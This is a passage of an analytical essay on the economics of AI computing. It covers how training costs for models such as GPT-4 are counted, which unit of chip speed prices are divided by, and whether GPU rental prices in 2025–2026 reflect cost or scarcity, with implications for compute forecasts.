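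These effects partly cancel in Cottier and colleagues' results because many runs used hardware that was no longer new. Lowering the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced their estimates by 15 percent on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent. The effect is larger on new hardware. In the illustration, increasing the loss from 17 to 25 percent raises the hardware cost by 30 percent.

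Using a fully written-off chip also has a cost. Its hourly cost in the accounts falls to just power and space, about 45 cents in the illustration, but an owner who uses the chip gives up any higher rent it could earn.

### Experiments and staff

The $40 million for GPT-4 covers one training run. Developers also train smaller versions, test ideas, restart failed runs, and fine-tune and evaluate the trained model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2.

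The evidence for that range is thin. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14 percent to the computing used for its main run, not counting failures and other experiments. About 63 percent of BLOOM's computing went to models other than the largest one. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the final run. An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole is that experimentation used half as much computing as training. All these figures predate 2024, and developers may divide their computing differently now.

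Research staff can cost as much as chips. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost when the researchers counted company shares as pay, and 19 to 33 percent when they did not. The researchers inferred staff numbers from the contributors listed in each model's publication, which named 25 people for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. Most contributors work on a model only part of the time, so the researchers had to guess how much. They consider Gemini Ultra's 49 percent unusually high, partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply.

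What GPT-4 cost therefore depends on what the total includes:

| What the total includes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware and energy for the final run, amortized | $40 million |
| Hardware for all experiments and training, amortized | $90 million |
| The same plus energy and research staff | About $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

The third row follows from the second, since hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development cost across the four models. None of the rows includes the cost of buying training data.

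A developer with complete records would still have some discretion over the middle rows. If it spends $30 million on an experiment and uses what it learns in three models, it could charge $10 million to each model or the full $30 million to the first. The final run has a clear beginning and end, so its cost is easier to compare between developers. However, by the median estimate, it accounts for less than half of the computing.

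## Which unit of computing the price is divided by

The price per unit of computing depends on which unit is used. At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 costs about $390 for each trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, $26 on 16-bit numbers and $13 on 8-bit numbers. These prices also fall at different rates, so the choice of unit can affect the measured trend as much as the hardware's price does.

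### Why shorter numbers are faster

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. With 32 bits it can distinguish about four billion values, with 16 bits about 65,000, with 8 bits 256, and with 4 bits only 16. Neural networks tolerate considerable rounding, and Nvidia points out that shorter numbers reduce computation, memory use and bandwidth use. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers also take up less of the chip, so designers can fit more of them, which is why halving the bits roughly doubles peak speed. The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

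The speedup from 32 to 16 bits is much larger, about 15-fold on the H100. Most of it comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017. Tensor cores make the H100 about seven times as fast even in a 19-bit format used in place of 32-bit numbers, and switching to 16-bit numbers doubles the speed again. The 32-bit speeds in Epoch AI's chip database exclude tensor cores.

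*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) described the best practice for training language models as 16-bit arithmetic for most of the work and 32-bit for a few sensitive parts. Some developers have since used fewer bits. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* cites reports that Cohere trained its Command A model in 8 bits.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the numeric format used to train 272 notable models. Each of the two main 16-bit formats was used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same path, it will be standard around 2028. Leading developers may be further along, since they disclose little about recent models and tended to adopt earlier formats before others did.

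### Four units and their trends

Our World in Data divides price by a chip's speed in 32-bit arithmetic, and warns that training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Other analysts divide by 16-bit speed, by speed in the shortest number format each chip supports, or by total processing performance (TPP), which weights speed by bit length.

| Unit | Speed of an H100 (trillions per second) | H100 price per unit | Yearly gain per dollar | Chips behind the trend |
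|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed | 66 | $390 | 38% | AI chips, 2010–2023 |
| 16-bit speed | 990 | $26 | 43% | Data center GPUs |
| Speed in the shortest format | 1,980 (8 bits) | $13 | 69% | The same GPUs |
| Total processing performance | 15,840 | $1.64 | 45% | Chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending |

TPP comes from US trade rules. The tariff text, as reprinted by the customs broker GOMSA (2026), defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,840 in either format. On any chip whose speed exactly doubles each time the bit length is halved, TPP equals 16-bit speed multiplied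 by 16. The two differ only when a designer speeds up one format more than the others, and the analyst then has to decide which format's figure to use.

The four growth rates come from different chips and years, so the unit doesn't explain all the differences between them. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit speed grew by 36 percent a year and 32-bit speed at a similar rate. Switching between those two units therefore mostly changes the level of an estimate rather than its growth rate.

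But the level matters when a buyer compares chips. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar. Epoch AI warned that 32-bit speed is biased against specialized AI chips.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison of trends, pricing the same data center GPUs in two units. The price of 16-bit speed fell by about 30 percent a year, and the price of speed in the shortest format fell by about 41 percent. Each year, a dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.70) as much 16-bit speed as the year before, and 1.69 times (1 ÷ 0.59) as much speed in the shortest format. Over five years, these gains compound to factors of about 6 and 14.

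The 30 percent figure may be too high. Zheng and colleagues put the V100 at $92 per trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200 at $16 in one place and $18 in another. At those prices, the cost fell only 21 or 22 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. Their data appear to include the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores, so part of the 30 percent decline may come from the one-time gain of adding them.

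The 69 percent rate can't continue indefinitely because part of it comes from shortening number formats, which can't go below 1 bit. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* gives the V100's peak as 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200's as 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a 72-fold increase. At 16 bits, the B200 is only 18 times as fast as the V100, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from going from 16 bits to 4. The gap between the 43 and 69 percent trends implies that the number of bits halves about every four years. At that pace, chips would reach 2 bits around 2028 and 1 bit around 2032.

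### What shorter numbers deliver in practice

Training speed rises much less than peak speed. Nvidia trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on GB200 chips in three formats. The peaks below follow from a TPP of about 40,000 for the GB200, and speeds are in trillions of operations per second per chip:

| Format | Peak | Measured | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,500 | 1,165 | 47% |
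| 8 bits | 5,000 | 1,547 | 31% |
| 4 bits | 10,000 | 1,850 | 19% |

Going from 16 to 4 bits quadruples peak speed, but training ran only 1.59 times as fast. If half of the 16-bit training time goes to arithmetic that speeds up in proportion as numbers get shorter, and half to work that doesn't speed up, training should be 1.33 times as fast at 8 bits and 1.6 times as fast at 4 bits. Nvidia's results were 1.33 and 1.59. Under the same assumption, even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the training speed.

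Two data points from one small model are weak evidence for an exact split, and Nvidia kept the last four layers in 16 bits during the 4-bit run. The results still suggest how to adjust a forecast. If 8-bit training replaces 16-bit training over five years, the doubling in peak speed would add about 15 percent a year, which compounds with the 43 percent trend to give 64 percent. With the measured gain of 1.33, the total would be about 51 percent.

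Some short formats don't speed up arithmetic. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New AI Data Types Emerge*, many chip designers use the newest ones only to compress numbers for storage and transfer, then expand them before calculating.

### Memory and text generation

Compression helps because memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits a chip's speed. Memory capacity is how much data fits in the memory beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can read or write per second. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory.

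A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. When it serves a single user, the chip has to read all the parameters for each token, which takes an H100 21 milliseconds at about 3,300 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The chip can therefore generate at most about 47 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the speed of those circuits would barely increase the output, but storing the parameters in 4 bits would nearly double it.

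Cloud providers get around this by serving many users together, so that one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each user. In the example, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters when about 300 users share a pass. But each conversation also takes up memory, and the model already fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so memory may run out long before the chip is serving 300 users.

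The H200 improves on the H100 in ways that speed-based units don't measure. It has the same 16-bit speed but 141 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth, according to Codesota's *Hardware* (2026). If the two chips cost the same, the H200 lowers the price of bandwidth by 29 percent, from about $7.90 to $5.60 per gigabyte per second, while the price of arithmetic doesn't change.

Soto and colleagues plot dollars per unit of bandwidth beside dollars per unit of speed for leading GPUs. Epoch AI's 2023 trends imply that bandwidth per dollar grew by roughly 18 percent a year, about half the rate for speed per dollar. The 32-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and speed per dollar every 2.1 years, so the typical chip's price, adjusted for inflation, can't have changed much. Bandwidth per dollar must then have grown about as fast as bandwidth itself, which doubled every 4.1 years.

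This estimate uses data that end in 2023 and combines samples of different sizes. Even so, if a company mainly generates text for a few users at a time, its costs will probably fall more slowly than the price per arithmetic operation.

### Utilization, networks and failures

Useful speed per dollar is peak speed per dollar multiplied by utilization. Utilization in AI training is between 20 and 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study. The H100 costs $26 per trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak speed, so it costs $37 per trillion useful operations per second at 70 percent utilization and $130 at 20 percent.

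Zheng and colleagues assume 40 percent utilization throughout. If utilization is stable, an error in this figure affects the level of a price but not its trend. However, utilization can change quickly. Nvidia reports that software improvements raised the GB300's speed in training DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months. That 27 percent gain equals about eight months of the 16-bit price trend, and owners got it without buying anything. Much of the software work went into keeping data close to the processor and sending messages between chips while they calculated.

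Large models don't fit on one chip, so the speed at which chips exchange data matters. Nvidia's direct link between H100s carries 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as the standard connection in ordinary computers. A gaming card with excellent speed per dollar can be useless for a large training run if it lacks such a link. Memory also matters, because a chip that holds more of the model spends less time waiting for other chips. Nvidia partly credits memory for the GB300's advantage over the GB200.

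Adding chips also raises the cost of each unit of work. In one round of MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how long hardware takes to train a model to a set quality, 2,560 Blackwell chips trained Llama 3.1 405B in 18.79 minutes, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training v5.1 With Blackwell Ultra*. In the next round, 8,192 chips took 7.07 minutes. The larger cluster used about 20 percent more chip-time, even though developers had had months to improve the software.

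Benchmarks that last a few minutes capture little of the time lost to failures, but production runs can last weeks or months, as Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* points out. At the BLOOM cluster's rate of up to two failures a week for 384 chips, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have about six a day. If the whole cluster lost 20 minutes to each failure, it would lose 8 percent of its time. Newer chips may fail less often, but benchmark results still need a deduction for failures before they are used in a training budget.

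### Measured throughput per dollar

With MLPerf results, analysts can divide price by completed training work instead of peak speed. Nvidia reports that GB300 systems trained Llama 3.1 405B more than 4 times as fast as systems of the H100's generation, and Particle.news reports that both sides of the comparison used the same number of GPUs. If an H100 cost $26,000 and a GB300 about $43,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, a dollar spent on GB300s bought at least 2.4 times as much training as a dollar spent on H100s. Across the full GB300 range of $38,000 to $49,000, that factor falls from 2.7 to 2.1.

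This is close to the 2.33 that Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* calculates from peak specifications. The agreement is reassuring, but it comes from only one model, and Nvidia chose which result to publicize. Training on the GB300 also used 4-bit arithmetic in part, so a developer that still trains in 16 bits should expect a lower figure.

For inference, which means running a trained model, the newest comparison lacks a price. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that a rack of Rubin chips delivered up to 3.7 times the output of a GB300 rack in September 2026. The gain per dollar depends on what Nvidia charges for the new rack:

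| Price of a Rubin rack relative to a GB300 rack | Output per dollar relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3.7 | 1.0 |

These are all upper limits, because 3.7 is the best result. Both racks ran in the same round of the benchmark, which matters because Nvidia's software improved inference by up to 1.6 times between the previous round and that one. Someone comparing a new Rubin result with an old GB300 result could have attributed a gain of almost 6 times to the chip.

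### A fixed unit or one that follows use

A fixed unit makes prices comparable across chips. An H100 costs $26 per trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a B200 at $40,000 costs 32 percent less. Dividing the B200's price by its 4-bit speed instead gives $4.40, which would overstate the fall as 83 percent. Anyone with a specification sheet can check a figure in a fixed unit, without having to know the number formats developers use, which many no longer disclose.

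But a fixed unit can become irrelevant, as US export officials have found. Their old measure of computer performance took operations on short numbers into account. They replaced it in 2006 because it no longer separated commodity machines from high-end supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, so it would exclude nearly all the work that accelerators now do for AI.

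Today's export rules use TPP, which again counts short number formats, and they sometimes add a second unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A limit on TPP alone would not restrict a chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory, even though such a chip could be good at generating text.

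A fixed unit is the right one for studying the history of chip technology. 16-bit speed or TPP works well from the arrival of tensor cores onward, and 32-bit speed is useful mainly for earlier chips. A forecaster who wants to know how much training a future budget will buy needs a unit that changes with the number formats used in training, which can be approximated by adding the measured gain from shorter formats to the 16-bit trend. Speed in the shortest format suits a company that already runs its models in that format for many users at once. For serving a few users at a time, bandwidth per dollar is the better guide until someone measures tokens per dollar on the same hardware.

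## Whether rents show cost or scarcity

Whatever the unit, a rental price may reflect what it costs to provide an hour of computing, or it may be high because customers want more chips than exist. A price that reflects costs should fall slowly as hardware improves, while one that reflects a shortage can fall within weeks.

### How competition sets a rent

An accelerator bought and installed for $40,000 costs about $2.04 an hour to own at full occupancy, including power and the building, if each year capital costs 10 percent and the chip loses 25 percent of its value. If rents stay above that level, cloud providers earn more than their cost of capital and order more chips, and the new capacity pushes rents down. If rents stay below it, providers stop ordering until demand catches up. With competing sellers and some spare capacity, the rent should settle near $2.04, or near $2.53 if a fifth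 of the hours go unsold.

New capacity takes months or years to build, so the supply of GPU-hours is almost fixed in the meantime. In a shortage, the rent rises until enough customers give up, so the rent depends on what the computing is worth to them. In a glut, rents can fall close to the cost of running the hardware, because owners have already paid for it and gain from any rent above that cost. Electricity, the main running cost, is about 9 cents an hour for this accelerator. Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned in October 2026 that an excess of GPUs would send rents into "freefall", according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. He compared this to the collapse in telecommunications prices after companies laid too much fiber around 2000.

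The cost of owning a chip includes the value it will lose, so it rises when owners expect much better chips soon. If they expect next year's chips to halve the value of this year's, the hardware in the example costs $2.74 an hour instead of $1.60. A high rent can then reflect cost rather than scarcity. Once the better chips arrive, nobody should pay more to rent an old chip than the same work costs on a new one, unless the new ones are sold out. SemiAnalysis recalls that, until late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably for this reason when Blackwell chips arrived.

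### The path of rents since 2023

Cloud customers first ran short of H100s in 2023 and 2024. How high rents peaked is hard to establish because most contracts were private. In spring 2026, however, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. One-year contracts cost roughly $2.00 to $2.70 an hour that spring, so the early contracts probably cost about the same. On-demand customers presumably paid more during the first shortage.

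By autumn 2025, providers had many unsold GPUs and cut prices to keep them occupied. The one-year H100 rate reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026), which uses Ornn's data, reports that in November the B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than the older H200.

One-year H100 contracts then rose above $2 by late January and reached $2.35 in March. Most spot rents in Ornn's data, by contrast, fell in the first quarter and recovered in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The B200's spot rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz, a venture investor, says spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, but in early 2026 H100 contract prices rose while spot prices fell.

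The B200 spike looks much smaller in posted prices. Silicon Data's B200 price was just under $5 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Part of the jump in Ornn's index may have come from cheap offers selling out. Tunguz found that in April some providers still charged little more for B200s than for H200s, while others charged far more.

Rents kept rising into the autumn. Silicon Data's H100 price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. On October 1, the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multiyear contracts for H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according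 to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

Rents rose by very different amounts for similar chips. From January to October, H100 rents rose 35 percent and H200 rents rose 160 percent, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The two chips have the same 16-bit speed, but the H200 has more memory. The cost of owning chips already in service can't have diverged that much in ten months, so the difference must come mainly from demand.

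Then rents began to fall. The B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to an index from the startup Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

Rents may have fallen more on long contracts than on short ones. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), which summarizes The Information's reporting, cites an executive who said multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. A second executive had signed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20 percent below the October average. Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell only 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. Two executives are a small sample, but a larger fall in long-contract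 rents would mean that customers expected the shortage to ease further.

### Rents compared with ownership cost

To separate cost from scarcity, the table compares these rents with the first-year cost of owning new hardware at full occupancy. The ranges reflect uncertainty about server prices. For the B300, they are based on an assumed price of $43,000, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for the closely related GB300, and an assumed power draw of about 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

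| Chip and date | Type of rent | Rent per hour | Ownership cost per hour | Rent ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $2.05–2.55 | 0.7–0.8 |
| H100, March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $2.05–2.55 | 0.9–1.1 |
| H100, August 2026 | Rental platforms | About $3.00 | $2.05–2.55 | 1.2–1.5 |
| B300, November 2025 | Liquid Compute index | $4.55 | $3.35–4.15 | 1.1–1.4 |
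| B300, end of October 2026 | Liquid Compute index | $7.72 | $3.35–4.15 | 1.9–2.3 |
| B300, late November 2026 | Liquid Compute index | $7.19 | $3.35–4.15 | 1.7–2.1 |

The H100's rental price hit a low in October 2025 that was below the cost of providing a new one, as expected when providers have unrented machines. The March price was close to cost, so the 38 percent rise in one-year contract prices could have been a recovery from a mild glut. Attributing the whole rise to scarcity would ignore the unusually low starting price.

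The B300's rent is much harder to explain by cost. For $7.72 to be its ownership cost, each chip would have to cost about $175,000 installed, compared with $66,000 to $87,000 in the table's assumptions. The prospect of better chips could explain the rent only if owners expected a B300 to lose roughly 60 to 80 percent of its value in its first year, which would be strange when customers were renewing contracts for much older chips at higher rates.

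Purchase prices seem to have risen much less than rents. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and 74.8 percent in the next. If Nvidia had raised prices much faster than its costs, its margin should have risen. Cloud providers therefore probably kept most of the increase in rents. However, Nvidia may have passed on higher memory costs with its usual markup, which would have raised prices without changing its margin.

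A shortage can also raise the purchase price itself, which makes the rent look like a normal cost. In September, a Chinese seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, while the highest rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM, a Chinese price-reporting service (*Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*). A year's rent was therefore 30 percent of the purchase price, less than the 35 percent needed to cover capital and lost value in the $40,000 example. But at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the asking price was $63,000 per GPU, roughly one and a half to two times the American estimates, so the scarcity was in the purchase price. SMM cautions that one quote can't represent the market.

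### Memory, demand, power and export rules

Memory is the best-documented cost increase. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were heading toward five times their level of a year earlier in early 2026. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that a seller in Shenzhen asked $3,170 for a 64-gigabyte module in September. A server with eight GPUs and two terabytes of memory needs 32 of these modules, which cost about $12,700 per GPU at that price. If the modules once cost a fifth as much, the increase adds about 40 cents per GPU-hour.

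If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price and Nvidia kept a 75 percent gross margin, a chip like the B200 would sell for about $12,800 more, which adds another 51 cents an hour. Together the two increases come to 91 cents, less than a third of the $3.17 rise in the B300's rent. Both assumptions are generous, so memory costs alone can't explain the rise.

Higher memory prices may have raised rents more by delaying new supply than by adding to costs. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by much more than their component costs had risen, and that some operators then postponed or abandoned projects. The owner of an existing H100 had bought its memory years earlier, so paid nothing extra, but could charge more because competitors added fewer machines.

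Demand also grew. Kress said the price of AI services per token had fallen nearly 60 percent since May while usage climbed. Cheaper tokens can raise chip rents if customers buy so many more that total computing grows. SemiAnalysis attributes demand in early 2026 partly to AI agents and to image and video generation. Developers also renewed contracts for their old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market. In China, the clearest sign of a shortage was that a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, 18 percent more than the top of the usual range, and could not find one.

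Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rents to releases of new AI models. The timing is weak evidence, because developers released models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, blames a lack of electricity for the H100's high rent. A power shortage would raise the rent of working chips by keeping new ones idle, and it could also make data center space more expensive. Part of the premium would then be a cost to the cloud provider and a gain to the data center's owner.

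A US rule contributed to the fall in November by affecting supply. The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires certain overseas data centers with Chinese customers to obtain licenses to buy advanced chips, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Sellers then began offering thousands of B300s. But Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that prices had started falling in October, so the rule probably accelerated an existing decline.

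SpaceX, which rents out large clusters, cut its spot price for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. New Street Research argues that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*. That may be right, but a seller has little reason to give up a premium that customers are still willing to pay.

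The speed of the decline also supports the scarcity explanation, because no chip, building or power contract became 20 percent cheaper in a few weeks. In late November the B300 still rented for about twice its ownership cost, so most of the premium remained.

### Why cloud estimates of training cost are higher

The same dispute affects estimates of what older AI models cost to train. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training runs using both the cost of owning the hardware and cloud rental rates. For the cloud estimates, they multiplied each run's chip-hours by the rate at its developer's most likely provider. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, because cloud providers had quoted them prices well below the public list. The cloud estimates were still about twice as high as the ownership estimates on average.

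*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work, attributes the difference between the cloud and ownership estimates to developers owning their hardware instead of renting it. But some of the difference comes from costs that the ownership method leaves out. Including them would raise GPT-4's ownership estimate from $40 million to about $75 million, close to the cloud estimate in Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, which was widely reported as $78 million. GPT-4 also finished training in August 2022, before the H100 shortage. Its twofold gap is therefore poor evidence of a scarcity premium.

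The gap can also widen as the hardware ages. Under the ownership method, a chip loses 28 percent of its value each year, while the cloud prices in the dataset were sparse and barely changed over time. After two years, the hourly hardware cost under the ownership method has fallen by about half, but a cloud customer may still be paying the old rate.

Neither method is always more accurate. The cloud method estimated $2 million for BLOOM, which actually cost $1.2 million, and the ownership estimate was closer. But for OPT-175B, the cloud method's estimate of $1.5 million was closer than the ownership estimate to the $2 million implied by the training log.

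The gap between the cloud and ownership estimates is far larger for Gemini Ultra than for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's widely reported cloud estimate was $191 million, 6.4 times the ownership estimate of $30 million. Both GPT-4 estimates include Nvidia's full margin. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, and the $5,000 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for each one includes only part of a chip designer's usual margin. The cloud price includes whatever Google charges outside customers for designing the chip and running the cloud, most of which the ownership estimate leaves out.

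Pricing Google's TPUs like equally fast GPUs, at about $12,100 each, would roughly correct for this. If hardware made up 90 percent of the $30 million, the ownership estimate would rise to about $66 million, and the gap would fall from 6.4 times to 2.9 times. The remaining gap could be Google's cloud margin or an error in either estimate.

### Real costs to buyers and owners

An economist measuring the resources computing uses should exclude the scarcity premium. When a B300's rent rises from $4.55 to $7.72, the chip doesn't use more silicon or electricity. The extra $3.17 is a transfer from the customer to the cloud provider. The economist should also be wary of ownership cost, because it includes Nvidia's margin.

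The customer still has to pay the $7.72, whatever the reason for the increase. A startup with $1 million can buy about 220,000 GPU-hours at the lower rent and 130,000 at the higher one. Anyone estimating what such a company can train should use the rent it will pay.

An owner also bears the premium, as an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative it gives up. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of its own H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. At an ownership cost of $2.04 per GPU-hour, the run costs $14.7 million. If the developer could have rented the chips out for $3 an hour, it gave up $21.6 million. If a glut had pushed the rent down to $1, it would have given up $7.2 million, less than the cost in its accounts.

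Many companies do have this alternative. In spring 2026, some customers divided up their rented clusters and sublet the parts. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported signs that developers had reserved too much capacity. But buyers will take only a limited amount at the current price. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants were sellers and 23 percent were buyers.

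For Gemini Ultra, $191 million is the opportunity cost only if Google could have rented out the whole cluster at that price for the same months. It probably couldn't have, which would make the opportunity cost lower. If Google had no other use for the chips, using them cost little more than the electricity.

### Data that would separate cost from scarcity

High rents and high ownership costs can look alike in a price index. They should differ in other data:

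| Data for the same chip and month | If rent reflects cost | If rent reflects scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Some machines are free | Nearly every machine is taken |
| Delivered price of a new server | Rises along with rent | Rises less than rent |
| Orders that fail at the posted price | Few | Many |
| Short and long contracts | Long ones cheaper only because chips age | Long ones much cheaper if customers expect relief |
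| Providers' return on new clusters | Close to the cost of capital | Well above it |

Occupancy is especially useful because low occupancy raises the cost of each hour sold. A rent of $3 an hour may only just cover the cost of an H100 that is idle a third of the time, but it leaves a large profit if every H100 is rented.

Rents can be closely correlated with hardware prices and still be several times higher than cost. *When we pay for AI cloud compute* (2025) compared 90 machines from five cloud providers and found a correlation of 0.9 between GPU purchase price and hourly rent. But at the posted rates, some of the machines would recover their purchase price in about six months of continuous use.

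The evidence from long contracts is mixed. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that four- and five-year deals typically earned cloud providers annual returns in the teens. Raising the return on a five-year contract from 10 to 15 percent adds only 13 percent to the hardware part of the rent, so those prices were fairly close to cost. But SpaceX's large customers reportedly pay about $10 to $12 for Blackwell chips. Their contracts allow cancellation with 90 days' notice after an initial period, so part of that price compensates SpaceX for the risk of idle machines.

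Prices for future rentals also conflict. SpaceX has offered H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below their rental price in late November, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. That suggests SpaceX expects a current shortage to ease. In China, a five-year H100 quote in October was only 3.4 percent below a one-year quote (SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*), which implies the seller expected rents to fall by less than 2 percent a year. The Chinese quote came before the November decline, and the buyer had not yet signed.

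Cloud providers have most of the missing data, and their lenders probably see some of it. In July, Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed GPUs and customer contracts. A lender making such a loan would want to know what the hardware cost, how much of it was rented out and at what price. Publishing even averages across several such loans, broken down by chip and contract length, would let outsiders calculate the scarcity premium directly.

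## How the choice of price changes forecasts

A hardware price enters most forecasts of AI compute through one of two equations:

future compute = spending × computing per dollar

future training cost = compute ÷ computing per dollar

According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, spending on accelerators rose 2.7-fold after inflation between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, from $22.4 billion to $60.1 billion. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got 6.6 times as much peak performance. An analyst who relied on the official price index for servers, which stayed flat, would have estimated that the amount of performance purchased had risen only about 2.7-fold.

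### Five years of compounding

Suppose a university spends the same inflation-adjusted amount on compute every year. What it can buy after five years depends entirely on the price trend:

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Basis | Computing after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Official server price index | 1× |
| 30% | Launch prices of leading GPUs | 3.7× |
| 49% | Average dollar spent on accelerators, 2023–2025 | 7.3× |

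With a gain of 30 percent a year, the university needs 7.6 years to reach the 7.3-fold increase, 2.6 years longer than with the faster trend, and with no gain it never reaches that increase.

Leading AI developers don't have fixed budgets, though. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. The faster a budget grows, the less the hardware trend affects the date at which a developer reaches a given amount of compute. This is how long it takes to reach 100 times today's computing:

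| Spending growth | No hardware gain | 30% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 17.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 2x a year | 6.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.5x a year | 3.7 years | 3.0 years | 2.8 years |

Using the 30 percent trend instead of the 49 percent trend puts the forecast result six years later if the budget is fixed, but only three months later if spending grows 3.5-fold a year.

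Spending can't grow that fast for long. Total capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster expansion of compute would require dramatic economic changes. Still, its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. As spending growth slows, forecasts move toward the top row of the table, where the choice of hardware price matters most.

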